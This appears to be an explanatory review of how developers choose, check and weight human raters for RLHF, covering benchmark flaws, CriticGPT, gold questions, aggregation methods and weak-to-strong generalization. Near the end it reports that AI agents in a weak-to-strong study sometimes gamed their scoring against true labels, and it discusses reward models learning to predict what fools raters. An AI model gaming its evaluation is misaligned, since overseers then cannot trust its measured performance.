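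SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems with automatic tests that decide whether a solution is correct. OpenAI assembled it in 2024 from 1,699 problems, some of which it knew were faulty. Three expert software engineers independently reviewed each problem so that OpenAI could filter those out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

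OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 didn't consistently solve them in 64 attempts. Faulty tests make problems hard to solve, so this group was likely to contain more of them than a random sample would. The review found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500, and any flawed problems among the other 362 would raise that share. Examining problems that the model failed also made OpenAI more likely to find tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones. In the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, rejecting correct answers was the less harmful error.

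A rough calculation suggests that the first reviewers tended to miss the same flaws. If one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a problem, and each reviewer independently missed 30% of flaws, all three would miss the same flaw only 2.7% of the time. At that rate, 82 flawed problems would survive only if about 3,000 had been flawed at the start, which is more than the 1,699 problems in the collection. Either each reviewer missed much more than 30% of flaws, or some flaws were hard for all of them to see.

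One flaw that OpenAI describes makes the second possibility easy to believe. The problem asked for a change to a program, and its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned. The function came from the original programmer's solution, so it would seem to belong there to someone reading the tests alongside that solution. The flaw is much more obvious to someone looking at a different solution that works but fails the tests.

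Experts eventually found these errors, so none was universal. But a developer who takes agreement among three good engineers as proof will sometimes be wrong. Faulty answer keys also make it harder to identify discerning raters with gold questions, because a rater who answers correctly can be marked wrong.

### Better raters or better tools

For some outputs, hiring good experts isn't enough, because they also need a lot of time. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Total rater time becomes a limit even when each item takes much less than that. If raters spent 50 minutes on each of the roughly 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data, the work would take 27,500 hours, or about 14 years for one person working full time.

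A developer can instead give its existing raters better tools. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. To get examples with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. Contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on those ratings by RLHF. The inserted bugs made the ratings more reliable, because a contractor who knows where the bug is can check whether a critique found it. Critics trained without these examples performed much worse.

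For comparison, contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT wrote their own critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals. They took about 50 minutes per critique, yet CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs. Contractors preferred AI-written critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time when the code contained errors that ChatGPT had made naturally.

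Some people might still catch these bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap between the contractors and the models mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming tools, and only then to the difficulty of the bugs. Different instructions might produce longer reviews, and different raters might know the tools better. The researchers think some people could surely outperform the models, but they didn't try to find any.

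Contractors also reviewed code by starting with CriticGPT's critique, which they could delete from, edit or add to. Their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time, a moderate improvement over the 50% expected if both groups were equally good.

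When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem in a ChatGPT training answer that a rater had called flawless, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. When a second contractor reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique, they found a problem that serious only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. If it criticised a quarter of the answers, for instance, it would have led contractors to serious problems in 6% of the whole set, the same share that a second contractor found without help. Its advantage would then be in showing raters where to look, which still saves a lot of work.

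CriticGPT also introduced new errors. It reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Contractors working with it removed some of these errors, but their critiques still contained more of them than critiques by unaided contractors.

False alarms could do disproportionate damage because every rater would be using the same critic. If many raters believed in the same imaginary bug, their errors would remain in the average rating instead of cancelling out. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new consistent ones, which could make RLHF worse. They didn't train a model on the assisted ratings, so they couldn't test whether the benefit outweighs this risk.

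Raters may be harder to mislead if they hear from two AI models that disagree. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the human judge couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. This 28-point gain is nearly as large as the 31-point gap between specialists and outsiders on GPQA, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. The readers whom Wen and colleagues studied heard only one side and often believed it when it was wrong. Debate may be less useful for judging code or a long proof, where a judge needs some expertise to follow the argument.

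AI tools can also help experts. An AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems that the mathematicians who originally vetted them had missed, according to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but it had people check them thoroughly before changing the answers. That check required mathematicians who could tell a real error from a false alarm, so Epoch AI still had to choose the right people even with better tools.

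## How to find the more discerning raters

To pick out the better raters, a developer needs a standard to measure their judgement against. The simplest standard is an answer key, but where one exists, as for sums or programs with a full set of tests, the developer can train the model on the key and hardly needs raters. Raters matter most for outputs that nobody can easily check, so a developer usually has to test them on outputs that are easy to check and hope that their skill carries over.

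For many outputs, people don't agree on what good judgement would be. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. The reply should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing anxiety, but these aims conflict, and raters who rank them differently will choose different replies. In two publicly available safety datasets, they found that raters had a great deal of freedom to decide which aims mattered most and often used it arbitrarily. A test built from such comparisons would partly measure whether a candidate ranks the aims as the developer does.

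### Agreement with the researchers

Ouyang and colleagues describe how OpenAI chose the raters for InstructGPT. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, ranked answers by quality and wrote replies to delicate prompts. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers did the first two tasks themselves and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They also graded the written replies and wanted an average of about 6 out of 7. These cut-offs were not strict, and the final choice was subjective. The researchers' judgement was the only standard apart from the candidates' opinions of their own abilities.

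A 75% cut-off is fairly high for judgements like these. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an earlier OpenAI project in which raters compared summaries and researchers checked how often people agreed.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% (±4) |
| Summaries | Raters with researchers | 77% (±2) |
| InstructGPT | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% (±1.5) |
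| InstructGPT | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% (±1.3) |

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) reports that crowd workers often disagreed with the researchers in an even earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues.

The raters of summaries agreed with the researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other, so a researcher could have failed a test that required 75% agreement with a colleague. InstructGPT's unscreened raters agreed with each other more than the screened ones did. Screening evidently didn't produce an unusually uniform group, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

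Selecting raters by how often they agree with the researchers favors people who share the researchers' mistakes as well as their skill. Suppose the researchers are consistently wrong about 16% of outputs. A rater who never makes a mistake then agrees with them 84% of the time, while a rater who makes exactly the same mistakes as the researchers agrees 100% of the time. A cut-off of 75% admits both raters, but raising it to 90% would exclude the more accurate one and keep the other.

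In the summary project, taking the majority verdict of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but leaving out workers with low agreement rates didn't help. These results fit a simple model in which everyone, researchers included, shares one verdict on each pair but sometimes departs from it at random. Under this model, the calculation used earlier for people who judged the same pairs twice gives a match with the shared verdict of about 84% for each researcher, 82% for a single rater and 92% for a majority of three raters. That majority should agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. If all raters depart from the shared verdict at about the same rate, dropping some of them helps little, and collecting extra votes helps more. But these agreement rates can't show whether the shared verdict was right.

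What counts as good judgement also depends on the instructions. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater who marked down a helpful but false answer would have broken the training instructions and followed the evaluation ones.

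Less is public about how developers selected raters in later work. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their models, finds no further information about how OpenAI selected raters for GPT-4 and its later work. The chipmaker NVIDIA left disputed pairs out of its public dataset HelpSteer2. This filters comparisons rather than raters, but it favours agreement in much the same way.

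### Gold questions

A developer can select raters without relying on opinions by mixing gold questions, which have known answers, into their ordinary work and keeping the people who answer them correctly. Raters must not be able to tell the gold questions from the rest.

A test made of gold questions also needs many questions to separate the better raters from the rest. Suppose one rater in five is right 80% of the time and the others are right 65% of the time. If the developer asks 20 gold questions and sets the pass mark at 16, 63% of the better raters pass, but so do 12% of the others. Because the others are four times as numerous, they make up 43% of those who pass. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 75, their share falls below 10%.

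The choice of questions matters even more than their number. In an earlier example, a certain kind of output misled most raters. One rater in five judged it correctly 80% of the time, and the others only about 24% of the time. If the two groups do equally well on ordinary outputs, even a thousand gold questions about ordinary outputs can't separate them. Five questions about the misleading kind, with a pass mark of four, would be enough. About 74% of the discerning raters would pass and only about 1% of the others, so more than nine in ten of those who passed would be discerning.

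However, the developer can only write those five questions if they already know about the trick. They could instead plant errors in good answers, as McAleese and colleagues did with ChatGPT's code. But training pushes a model towards errors that raters miss, whereas a person who inserts a bug isn't trying to win a rater's approval. A rater who finds planted bugs might therefore still overlook the errors that survive training.

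Another option is to test raters' general ability and hope that it carries over to rating. Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave ten people a 20-question test of rationality and then had them judge GPT-4's answers to similar questions. The high scorers repeated their own verdicts 92% of the time, compared with 45% for the low scorers, and were closer to an answer key written by one doctoral student. These results are only suggestive, because the sample was tiny, the second task was nearly the same as the test, and the low scorers' 45% is slightly below the 50% that coin flips would give.

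### Past accuracy and select crowds

Gold questions can also rank raters instead of just passing or failing them. Psychologists who study forecasts call a small group chosen this way a select crowd. Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick reported in 2014 that averaging the judgments of about five people with the best records did well across a wide range of real datasets. Relying on the single best judge is riskier, because that person may have ranked first by luck. Averaging everyone lets weak judges dilute the strong ones.

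Luck makes past accuracy less informative than it looks. Suppose raters' true accuracy averages 70%, with a variance between raters of $\tau^2$, and that a test measures each person with an error variance of $V$. The best estimate of a rater's true accuracy moves from 70% towards her test score by the fraction

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points and the test has 20 questions, ω is about 0.19. A rater who scores 80% is then probably right about 72% of the time, barely better than average. With 200 questions, ω is about 0.70 and the estimate rises to 77%.

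Selecting people by their past accuracy works well for forecasts because the inflation rate or the election result eventually shows who was right. Most outputs that raters judge are never tested this way. When some are, as when a program later fails in use, a developer could record how often each rater was right, but that record would only be a guide to how well the rater judges similar outputs.

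### Expert checks and repeated questions

When there is no answer key, a developer can have an expert check some of each rater's work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how many items the expert would need to check. They assume that a rater judges some share η of the comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest, and that careful raters can legitimately disagree.

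Carelessness is hard to detect when careful people disagree with each other. Suppose 70% of careful people would prefer answer A. A careful rater then agrees with a careful expert $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random. To distinguish them with a 5% risk of error either way, the expert would need to inspect about 420 such comparisons. If 95% of careful people prefer A, the careful rater agrees 90.5% of the time and about ten comparisons are enough.

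Real datasets contain many close calls. On three of the four that Liu and colleagues examined, checking a rater reliably took roughly 100 to 500 items, even under optimistic assumptions. A rater might produce 1,000 judgements a week, so Liu and colleagues point out that a developer who could afford to have experts check hundreds of them could hire the experts to do the rating instead. The experts' judgements would then need checking too.

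They propose giving each rater some comparisons twice, without an expert. If a careful rater changes her mind with probability δ/2, the chance that her two verdicts match is

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

Differences between people no longer matter, because each rater is compared only with herself. This check needs fewer items than an expert's check when careful people seldom change their minds, but the developer has to know how often they do. The match rate in the two-session study of chatbots' memory described earlier was 68%. If careful people never changed their minds, that rate would mean that the participants were careful only 36% of the time. The figure rises to 60% if careful people repeat themselves 80% of the time, and to 100% if they repeat themselves only 68% of the time.

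Repeating comparisons can't detect an error that a rater makes consistently, and neither can Ghafouri and colleagues' filtering by consistency. Liu and colleagues' model treats poor work as random choices, so it counts a rater who always prefers the longer answer as perfectly careful.

### Paying for good judgement

A developer can use these checks to decide what to pay people, as well as whom to keep. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a check with pay that rises steadily with the score on it. They measure how much the company loses compared with being able to observe the quality of the work directly. With steadily rising pay, this loss is inversely proportional to the number of items checked, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter. With the all-or-nothing bonus, the same increase cuts it only to a little under half. They prove that no other form of contract makes the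 loss shrink at a faster rate than steadily rising pay.

Such pay should reduce carelessness, but raters will aim at whatever the check measures. Paying them to agree with an expert encourages them to guess what the expert thinks. Paying them to give the same verdict twice encourages them to use simple rules that are easy to repeat, such as choosing the answer with a list. Paying for correct verdicts avoids both problems, but it requires an answer key and doesn't help raters who try but still can't see the error. In a study by Wen and colleagues, readers earned twice as much for a correct verdict and still accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers.

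### Agreement with other raters

Comparing raters with one another is cheaper than any of these checks because it needs only several verdicts on the same output, without an expert or known answers. It works when most raters are right and the errors are scattered, but does harm when most raters share an error.

In the earlier example of the essay with invented references, each of the seven raters who overrated it agrees with six of the other nine, while each of the three who checked the references agrees with only two. A developer who drops the raters with the lowest agreement would lose the three who were right, and the average error would rise from 3.5 to 5.

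A more refined method estimates how reliable each rater is and gives reliable raters more weight. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979 for cases where several doctors record the same patient's condition and nobody knows the truth. The full version estimates separately how often a rater accepts wrong outputs and how often she rejects right ones. In a simpler version, each rater has a single accuracy, and right and wrong outputs are equally common. The simpler algorithm runs as follows.

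1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy, $a_i$, as the share of outputs on which she matches the current guesses.
3. Let the raters vote again on each output, giving each vote a weight of $\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}$. The difference between the two sides' total weights is the log-odds that the heavier side is right.
4. Return to the second step, counting each guess in proportion to its probability, and repeat until the estimates settle.

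When raters err independently, this method can find a small minority of good judges. A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one excellent rater can outvote seven mediocre ones.

Suppose five raters judge ten outputs, three of which are misleading. Raters A, B and C get all three misleading outputs wrong, while D and E get them right. Each rater also makes one careless mistake, all on different ordinary outputs. The majority is then right on all seven ordinary outputs and wrong on the three misleading ones.

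| Raters | True accuracy | First estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60% | 90% | 89% |
| D and E | 90% | 60% | 58% |

The algorithm rates the two groups almost exactly the wrong way round. In its first weighted vote, it gives A, B and C a weight of 2.20 each, and D and E a weight of 0.41 each. It therefore gives the majority a 99.7% probability of being right about the misleading outputs. A simple 3–2 vote would also have been wrong, but it would have shown that the raters were divided.

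The full version has the same weakness because it also assumes that raters' errors are independent, given the truth about an output. The three raters in the example violate that assumption.

A few known answers can make a large difference. If the developer supplies the correct verdict on one of the three misleading outputs and holds it fixed, the estimates slowly reverse until the algorithm accepts D and E's verdicts on the other two. The result won't always be so neat, but it suggests that gold questions of the right kind are more useful when combined with everyone's ordinary verdicts than as a separate test. The developer still has to find one example of the trick first.

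### Looking for an informed minority

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find a correct minority without any known answers. They ask each person what the answer is and how many other people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular one.

The best-known example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict a large majority for yes, and more people answer no than predicted.

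The same could happen with raters. Suppose 65% of them approve an essay with invented references and 35% reject it. The approvers see nothing wrong and predict that 85% of raters will approve. The rejecters have checked the references but know that few people bother, so they predict 75%. The average prediction is

$$0.65 \times 85\% + 0.35 \times 75\% = 81.5\%$$

Only 65% actually approved, so rejection is surprisingly popular, and the method correctly selects the minority's answer. A developer could also track which raters most often choose the surprisingly popular answer and give them more of the work.

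The method depends on the minority understanding why others go wrong. If the raters who reject the essay think its invented references are easy to spot, they might predict that only 25% will approve. The average prediction then falls to 64%, approval becomes slightly more popular than predicted, and the method produces the wrong verdict. It can also favor a mistaken minority. If a few raters reject a sound answer because of a fringe theory that most people don't know exists, rejection will be more common than predicted, and the method will count the answer as bad.

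Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and doctors' judgements of skin lesions. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. Those questions have definite answers, and many people answered each one. Developers often collect too few verdicts on each comparison to measure how popular an answer is. The method also can't help when an output fools every rater, because there is no minority who judged it correctly.

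### Correcting raters instead of replacing them

A developer may be able to keep everyone and adjust for their habits. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, takes a reward model trained on a whole pool and fits a separate correction for each rater:

$$\text{rater's score} = \alpha_i \times \text{reward model's score} + c_i$$

The offset $c_i$ shows how generous or harsh the rater is, and the slope $\alpha_i$ shows how much of the scale she uses. A correction based on few ratings would be unreliable, so Raj pulls each correction towards the pool's average, using the same fraction ω as in the section on past accuracy.

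On the scores of 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset, this reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale, or by 8.6%. Fitting each person separately, without the pull towards the average, reduced it by 7.0%. On PluriHarms, the improvement was 9.7%. Part of the gain comes from learning how high each person's scores tend to be, not how they judge particular answers, since some of it remained when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores.

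The correction doesn't make the reward model better at ranking answers. Raj proves that it can't change which of two answers scores higher as long as the slope is positive, and the model ranked 68.3% of pairs correctly both before and after. The method can still matter for training, which uses the size of the scores as well as their order. But it predicts what each rater will say, including her mistakes, and every correction moves towards the pool's average, which still contains any error that the whole pool shares.

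### Choosing whom to ask during training

Daniels-Koch and Freedman built the choice of rater into training. They trained simulated robots on feedback from four artificial raters, each reliable in different situations. In a walking task, picking the most reliable rater for each comparison, rather than a random one, raised the average final reward from 259 to 890. In a pole-balancing task, the average rose from 396 to 756, but the results varied so much over five runs that this gain is much less certain.

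These gains show how much perfect knowledge of raters' expertise would help, because the program had exact figures for how reliable each rater was about each situation. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody has this information about real people, and they leave open how to estimate it.

The most reliable rater isn't always the best one to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, add a reliability $k$ for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

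$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A rater with $k = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a very large $k$ always chooses the better answer. If A is only slightly better than B, the choices of a rater with a very large $k$ show that A is better but not by how much. A rater who sometimes mixes up answers of similar quality will choose B fairly often, which shows that the gap is small. In simulations with 21 raters, a program that chose the most informative rater for each comparison learned the scores more accurately than one that always chose the most reliable rater.

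This is a good reason not to keep only the most decisive raters, since RLHF depends on the size of the gaps. But the benefit comes entirely from random slips, whose frequency the program is given in advance. Barnett and colleagues note that their model doesn't account for systematic biases. If raters choose B because it flatters them, the program will underestimate A's lead or put B ahead.

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) also let the program decide when a question is worth asking. In one simulation, the program recommends conferences to a student and can ask any of three professors which kinds of paper are relevant. One professor answers at random, one almost at random and one almost perfectly. A program that could choose among the professors learned the student's needs much more accurately than one that got a random professor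 each time. The second program typically failed to find the best conference.

Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate reliability from raters' choices instead of assuming it. Each rater judges the same comparison many times. A rater who picks the better answer 88% of the time has about twice the reliability of one who picks it 73% of the time. This calculation requires knowing which answer is better, so the comparison is a gold question. They also warn that biased estimates could lead a program to consult some groups too rarely.

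All three studies used simulated raters, and in the last two the raters want the same thing and differ only in how often they make mistakes. Their reliability can't fall below zero, the level at which a rater is right half the time. The model therefore can't represent a rater who picks the correct answer only 35% of the time, as in the earlier example of an output that fools most people, or one who is excellent on most outputs but reliably wrong about one kind.

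## Training a model on a small group's judgements

Discerning raters are only useful if the trained model reflects their judgement. They can label only a tiny share of what the model will write, and the reward model has to predict how they would judge the rest. Training then pushes the model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so a mistake that the raters rarely make can still become common in the finished model.

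### How many labels a small group can supply

Five raters who spend ten minutes on each comparison, as WebGPT's raters did, together make about 1,200 comparisons in a 40-hour week. They would need about six months to make one comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested how much data a reward model needs. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of the raters and trained smaller ones on its choices. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did little better than chance, whatever their size. Above that, more data helped all of them. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Five careful raters would pass 2,000 comparisons in their second week.

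In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment with a much larger model as the rater and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the best improvement that each reward model could produce in a language model's answers. This improvement rose roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On such a curve, half of the rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons has occurred by about 10,000, which would take the five raters two months. The early part of the curve is hard to apply to real raters because the experiment used 300 comparisons per prompt. Its smallest dataset therefore covered only two prompts, whereas a developer would spread 600 comparisons over many more.

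They also tested random errors, which reversed about a third of the labels. The improvement followed the same kind of curve, though less closely. As in the earlier arithmetic, more labels can make up for random errors but not for a mistake the whole pool shares.

### Aiming the labels at hard cases

A developer can reduce the number of labels needed from a small group by asking for them only where a cheaper rater is likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) does this with an AI model as the cheaper rater.

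1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, following a short written description of a good answer.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and rank the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
3. They trust the labels at the top of the ranking and reverse those at the very bottom, where the reward model strongly disagrees. People label the comparisons just above the bottom.
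4. The researchers train a new reward model on the trusted labels and the human ones, counting each human label several times, and repeat the process.

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels alone gave an accuracy of 74.7%. Human labels on 6% of the dataset, about 9,700 comparisons, raised this to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, human labels on 7% raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues describe this as matching full human labelling. On HH-RLHF, each human label on a targeted comparison added about 16 times as much accuracy as one on a randomly chosen comparison.

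The researchers then trained language models on the different sets of labels. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each trained model's answers with those of a model that had no preference training. The table shows how often Claude preferred the trained model's answers.

| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random comparisons | 52.5% | 59.8% |
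| GPT-4o, with human labels on hard comparisons | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels from the two public datasets rather than hiring anyone to make them. They then trained a reward model on these labels, reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR), and treated the result as the truth. They did this because public labels contain many mistakes, and a model trained on the altered HH-RLHF labels did better, winning 55.7% of comparisons against 51.0% for the original labels.

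Still, 25% is far more than the share of HH-RLHF that Yeh and colleagues could identify as plainly mislabelled. Some of the reversed labels probably reflected legitimate differences of taste, or something unusual that a careful rater had noticed. Labels that already fit one reward model are also easier for another to learn, so 89.6% may overstate how well the method would match real people. The experiment shows that a few thousand labels can correct an AI rater across a large dataset, but not that the process would preserve a discerning group's particular insight.

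The method can also miss consistent errors. If GPT-4o keeps making the same mistake, the reward model learns it and scores those comparisons the way GPT-4o labelled them, so they end up in the trusted part of the ranking. People check only a sample of that part, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 comparisons on HH-RLHF. A mistake that affected 1% of those comparisons would turn up once or twice. Xu and colleagues designed this check to catch a major misunderstanding of the task, and it may well be enough for that.

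### Careful labels and what a model learns from them

Some people hope that a small dataset could completely solve the problem of rater errors. In an online discussion of OpenAI's research, one participant imagined labelling about 10,000 responses without time pressure, with many people checking each label until they were nearly certain of it. If a reward model learned from these labels and generalised properly, it could judge all other responses, and the developer would no longer depend on tired or hurried raters.

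A researcher replied that "generalised properly" is the hard part. Even if every label is correct, a reward model could learn to pick either the better answer or the answer that these careful raters would approve. These two rules give different results only on outputs that would fool the raters, and the dataset contains none of those, since all its labels are correct. Which rule the model learns then depends on which is easier for it to learn.

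A few remaining mistakes favour the second rule. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 labels are wrong in a way that the model can recognise. Training maximises the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the raters' actual choices. A model that gives the truly better answer a 99% chance every time has only a 1% chance of predicting each wrong label. A model that predicts the raters has a 99% chance. The second model gains

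$$100 \times \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 460$$

in log-likelihood, which is a strong push towards imitation. If the mistakes follow no pattern, the model can't predict them without memorising each one, and the advantage disappears.

For this reason, Yudkowsky expects a model to imitate its raters. Others expect a capable model to do better than its raters, because it has already learned a lot about what makes answers correct and needs the labels only to learn what the developer wants.

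### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with AI models in both roles. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples, making the mistakes of a weak model. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which set a ceiling. They measured success as

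$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

A student that merely copies its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

Students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers but over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. On the task most relevant to RLHF, predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. If a teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student that recovered 10% of the gap would reach 62%.

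The students also picked up some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, which would be impossible if they had learned only its correct answers. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student should end up copying its teacher exactly. A small dataset therefore gives the model less opportunity to learn the raters' mistakes.

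Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by also training students to be confident in their own predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. None of their methods came close to closing the gap on ChatGPT preferences.

Larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller ones did, which seems to contradict Yudkowsky's view that more capable learners make the problem worse. But Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this result for human raters. A large language model has read an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes, but it has little reason to know how a small language model goes wrong. Their early experiments also suggest that students do worse when the teacher's errors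 are easy to imitate.

Later work offers some explanations for why students can beat their teachers. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves for a simple mathematical model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and get the hard ones from its own earlier training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests a similar explanation, that each model knows things the other doesn't. This could explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher at 70%. According to *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), a student gains more the more it disagrees with its teacher.

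If that is right, a model should be able to correct its raters' errors when it has independent information, such as about a historical date or a piece of code. It is less likely to do so when that information comes from people with the same blind spot. For example, raters may believe a popular falsehood that the model also learned from the internet.

A strong model might help choose raters. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a student model learned from several teachers and adjusted how much weight to give each. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which one was best. These teachers were AI models too, so the result may not carry over to people whose errors are easy for the student to predict.

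### Progress since 2023

Small experiments have improved on Burns and colleagues' poor result on chat preferences. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, with a teacher model of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two of the researchers had recovered 23% of the gap after spending seven days tuning existing methods, while the agents recovered 97% within five days.

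The agents had help that a developer with fallible raters wouldn't have. They could submit predictions and see their score against the true labels as often as they liked, and they sometimes found ways to game it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The method combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's own predictions, giving the teacher less weight where its labels seem unreliable. It had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment, but it improved Sonnet 4's result by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that they didn't elicit the large model's predictions well enough.

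A reward model can do well on data like its training data and fail elsewhere. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained student models on a teacher's labels from one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, such as harmlessness. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on the dataset it had trained on but by only 0.52 points on another. The researchers then changed the training to discourage large shifts in the students' internal representations. This raised one student's lead on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points, though another student still ended up 2.61 points below its teacher. A small group that labels only a few kinds of prompt could easily produce a reward model with the same weakness, and a test on held-out labels from the same group wouldn't reveal it.

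A selected group will also be most reliable on outputs that are easy to check. The evidence conflicts on whether training on easy cases prepares a model for hard ones, which is a separate question from whether the model copies mistakes. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Hase and colleagues, in which easy training data was almost as good as hard data for solving hard problems. It also describes work by Sun and colleagues, who found that reward models trained on easy data can handle harder data even when language models trained on it don't.

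Kordi and colleagues used past results from thousands of AI models to sort the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty. They trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap grew, and it sometimes left a model worse than before. Difficulty for models also had little relation to difficulty for people, so a developer who labels the questions raters find easy may not be giving the model easy cases.

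The training method may explain part of the conflict. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small problems improved results on larger ones with every method except ordinary fine-tuning, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best. Kordi and colleagues didn't test reward models, so their result doesn't overturn Sun and colleagues' more encouraging one.

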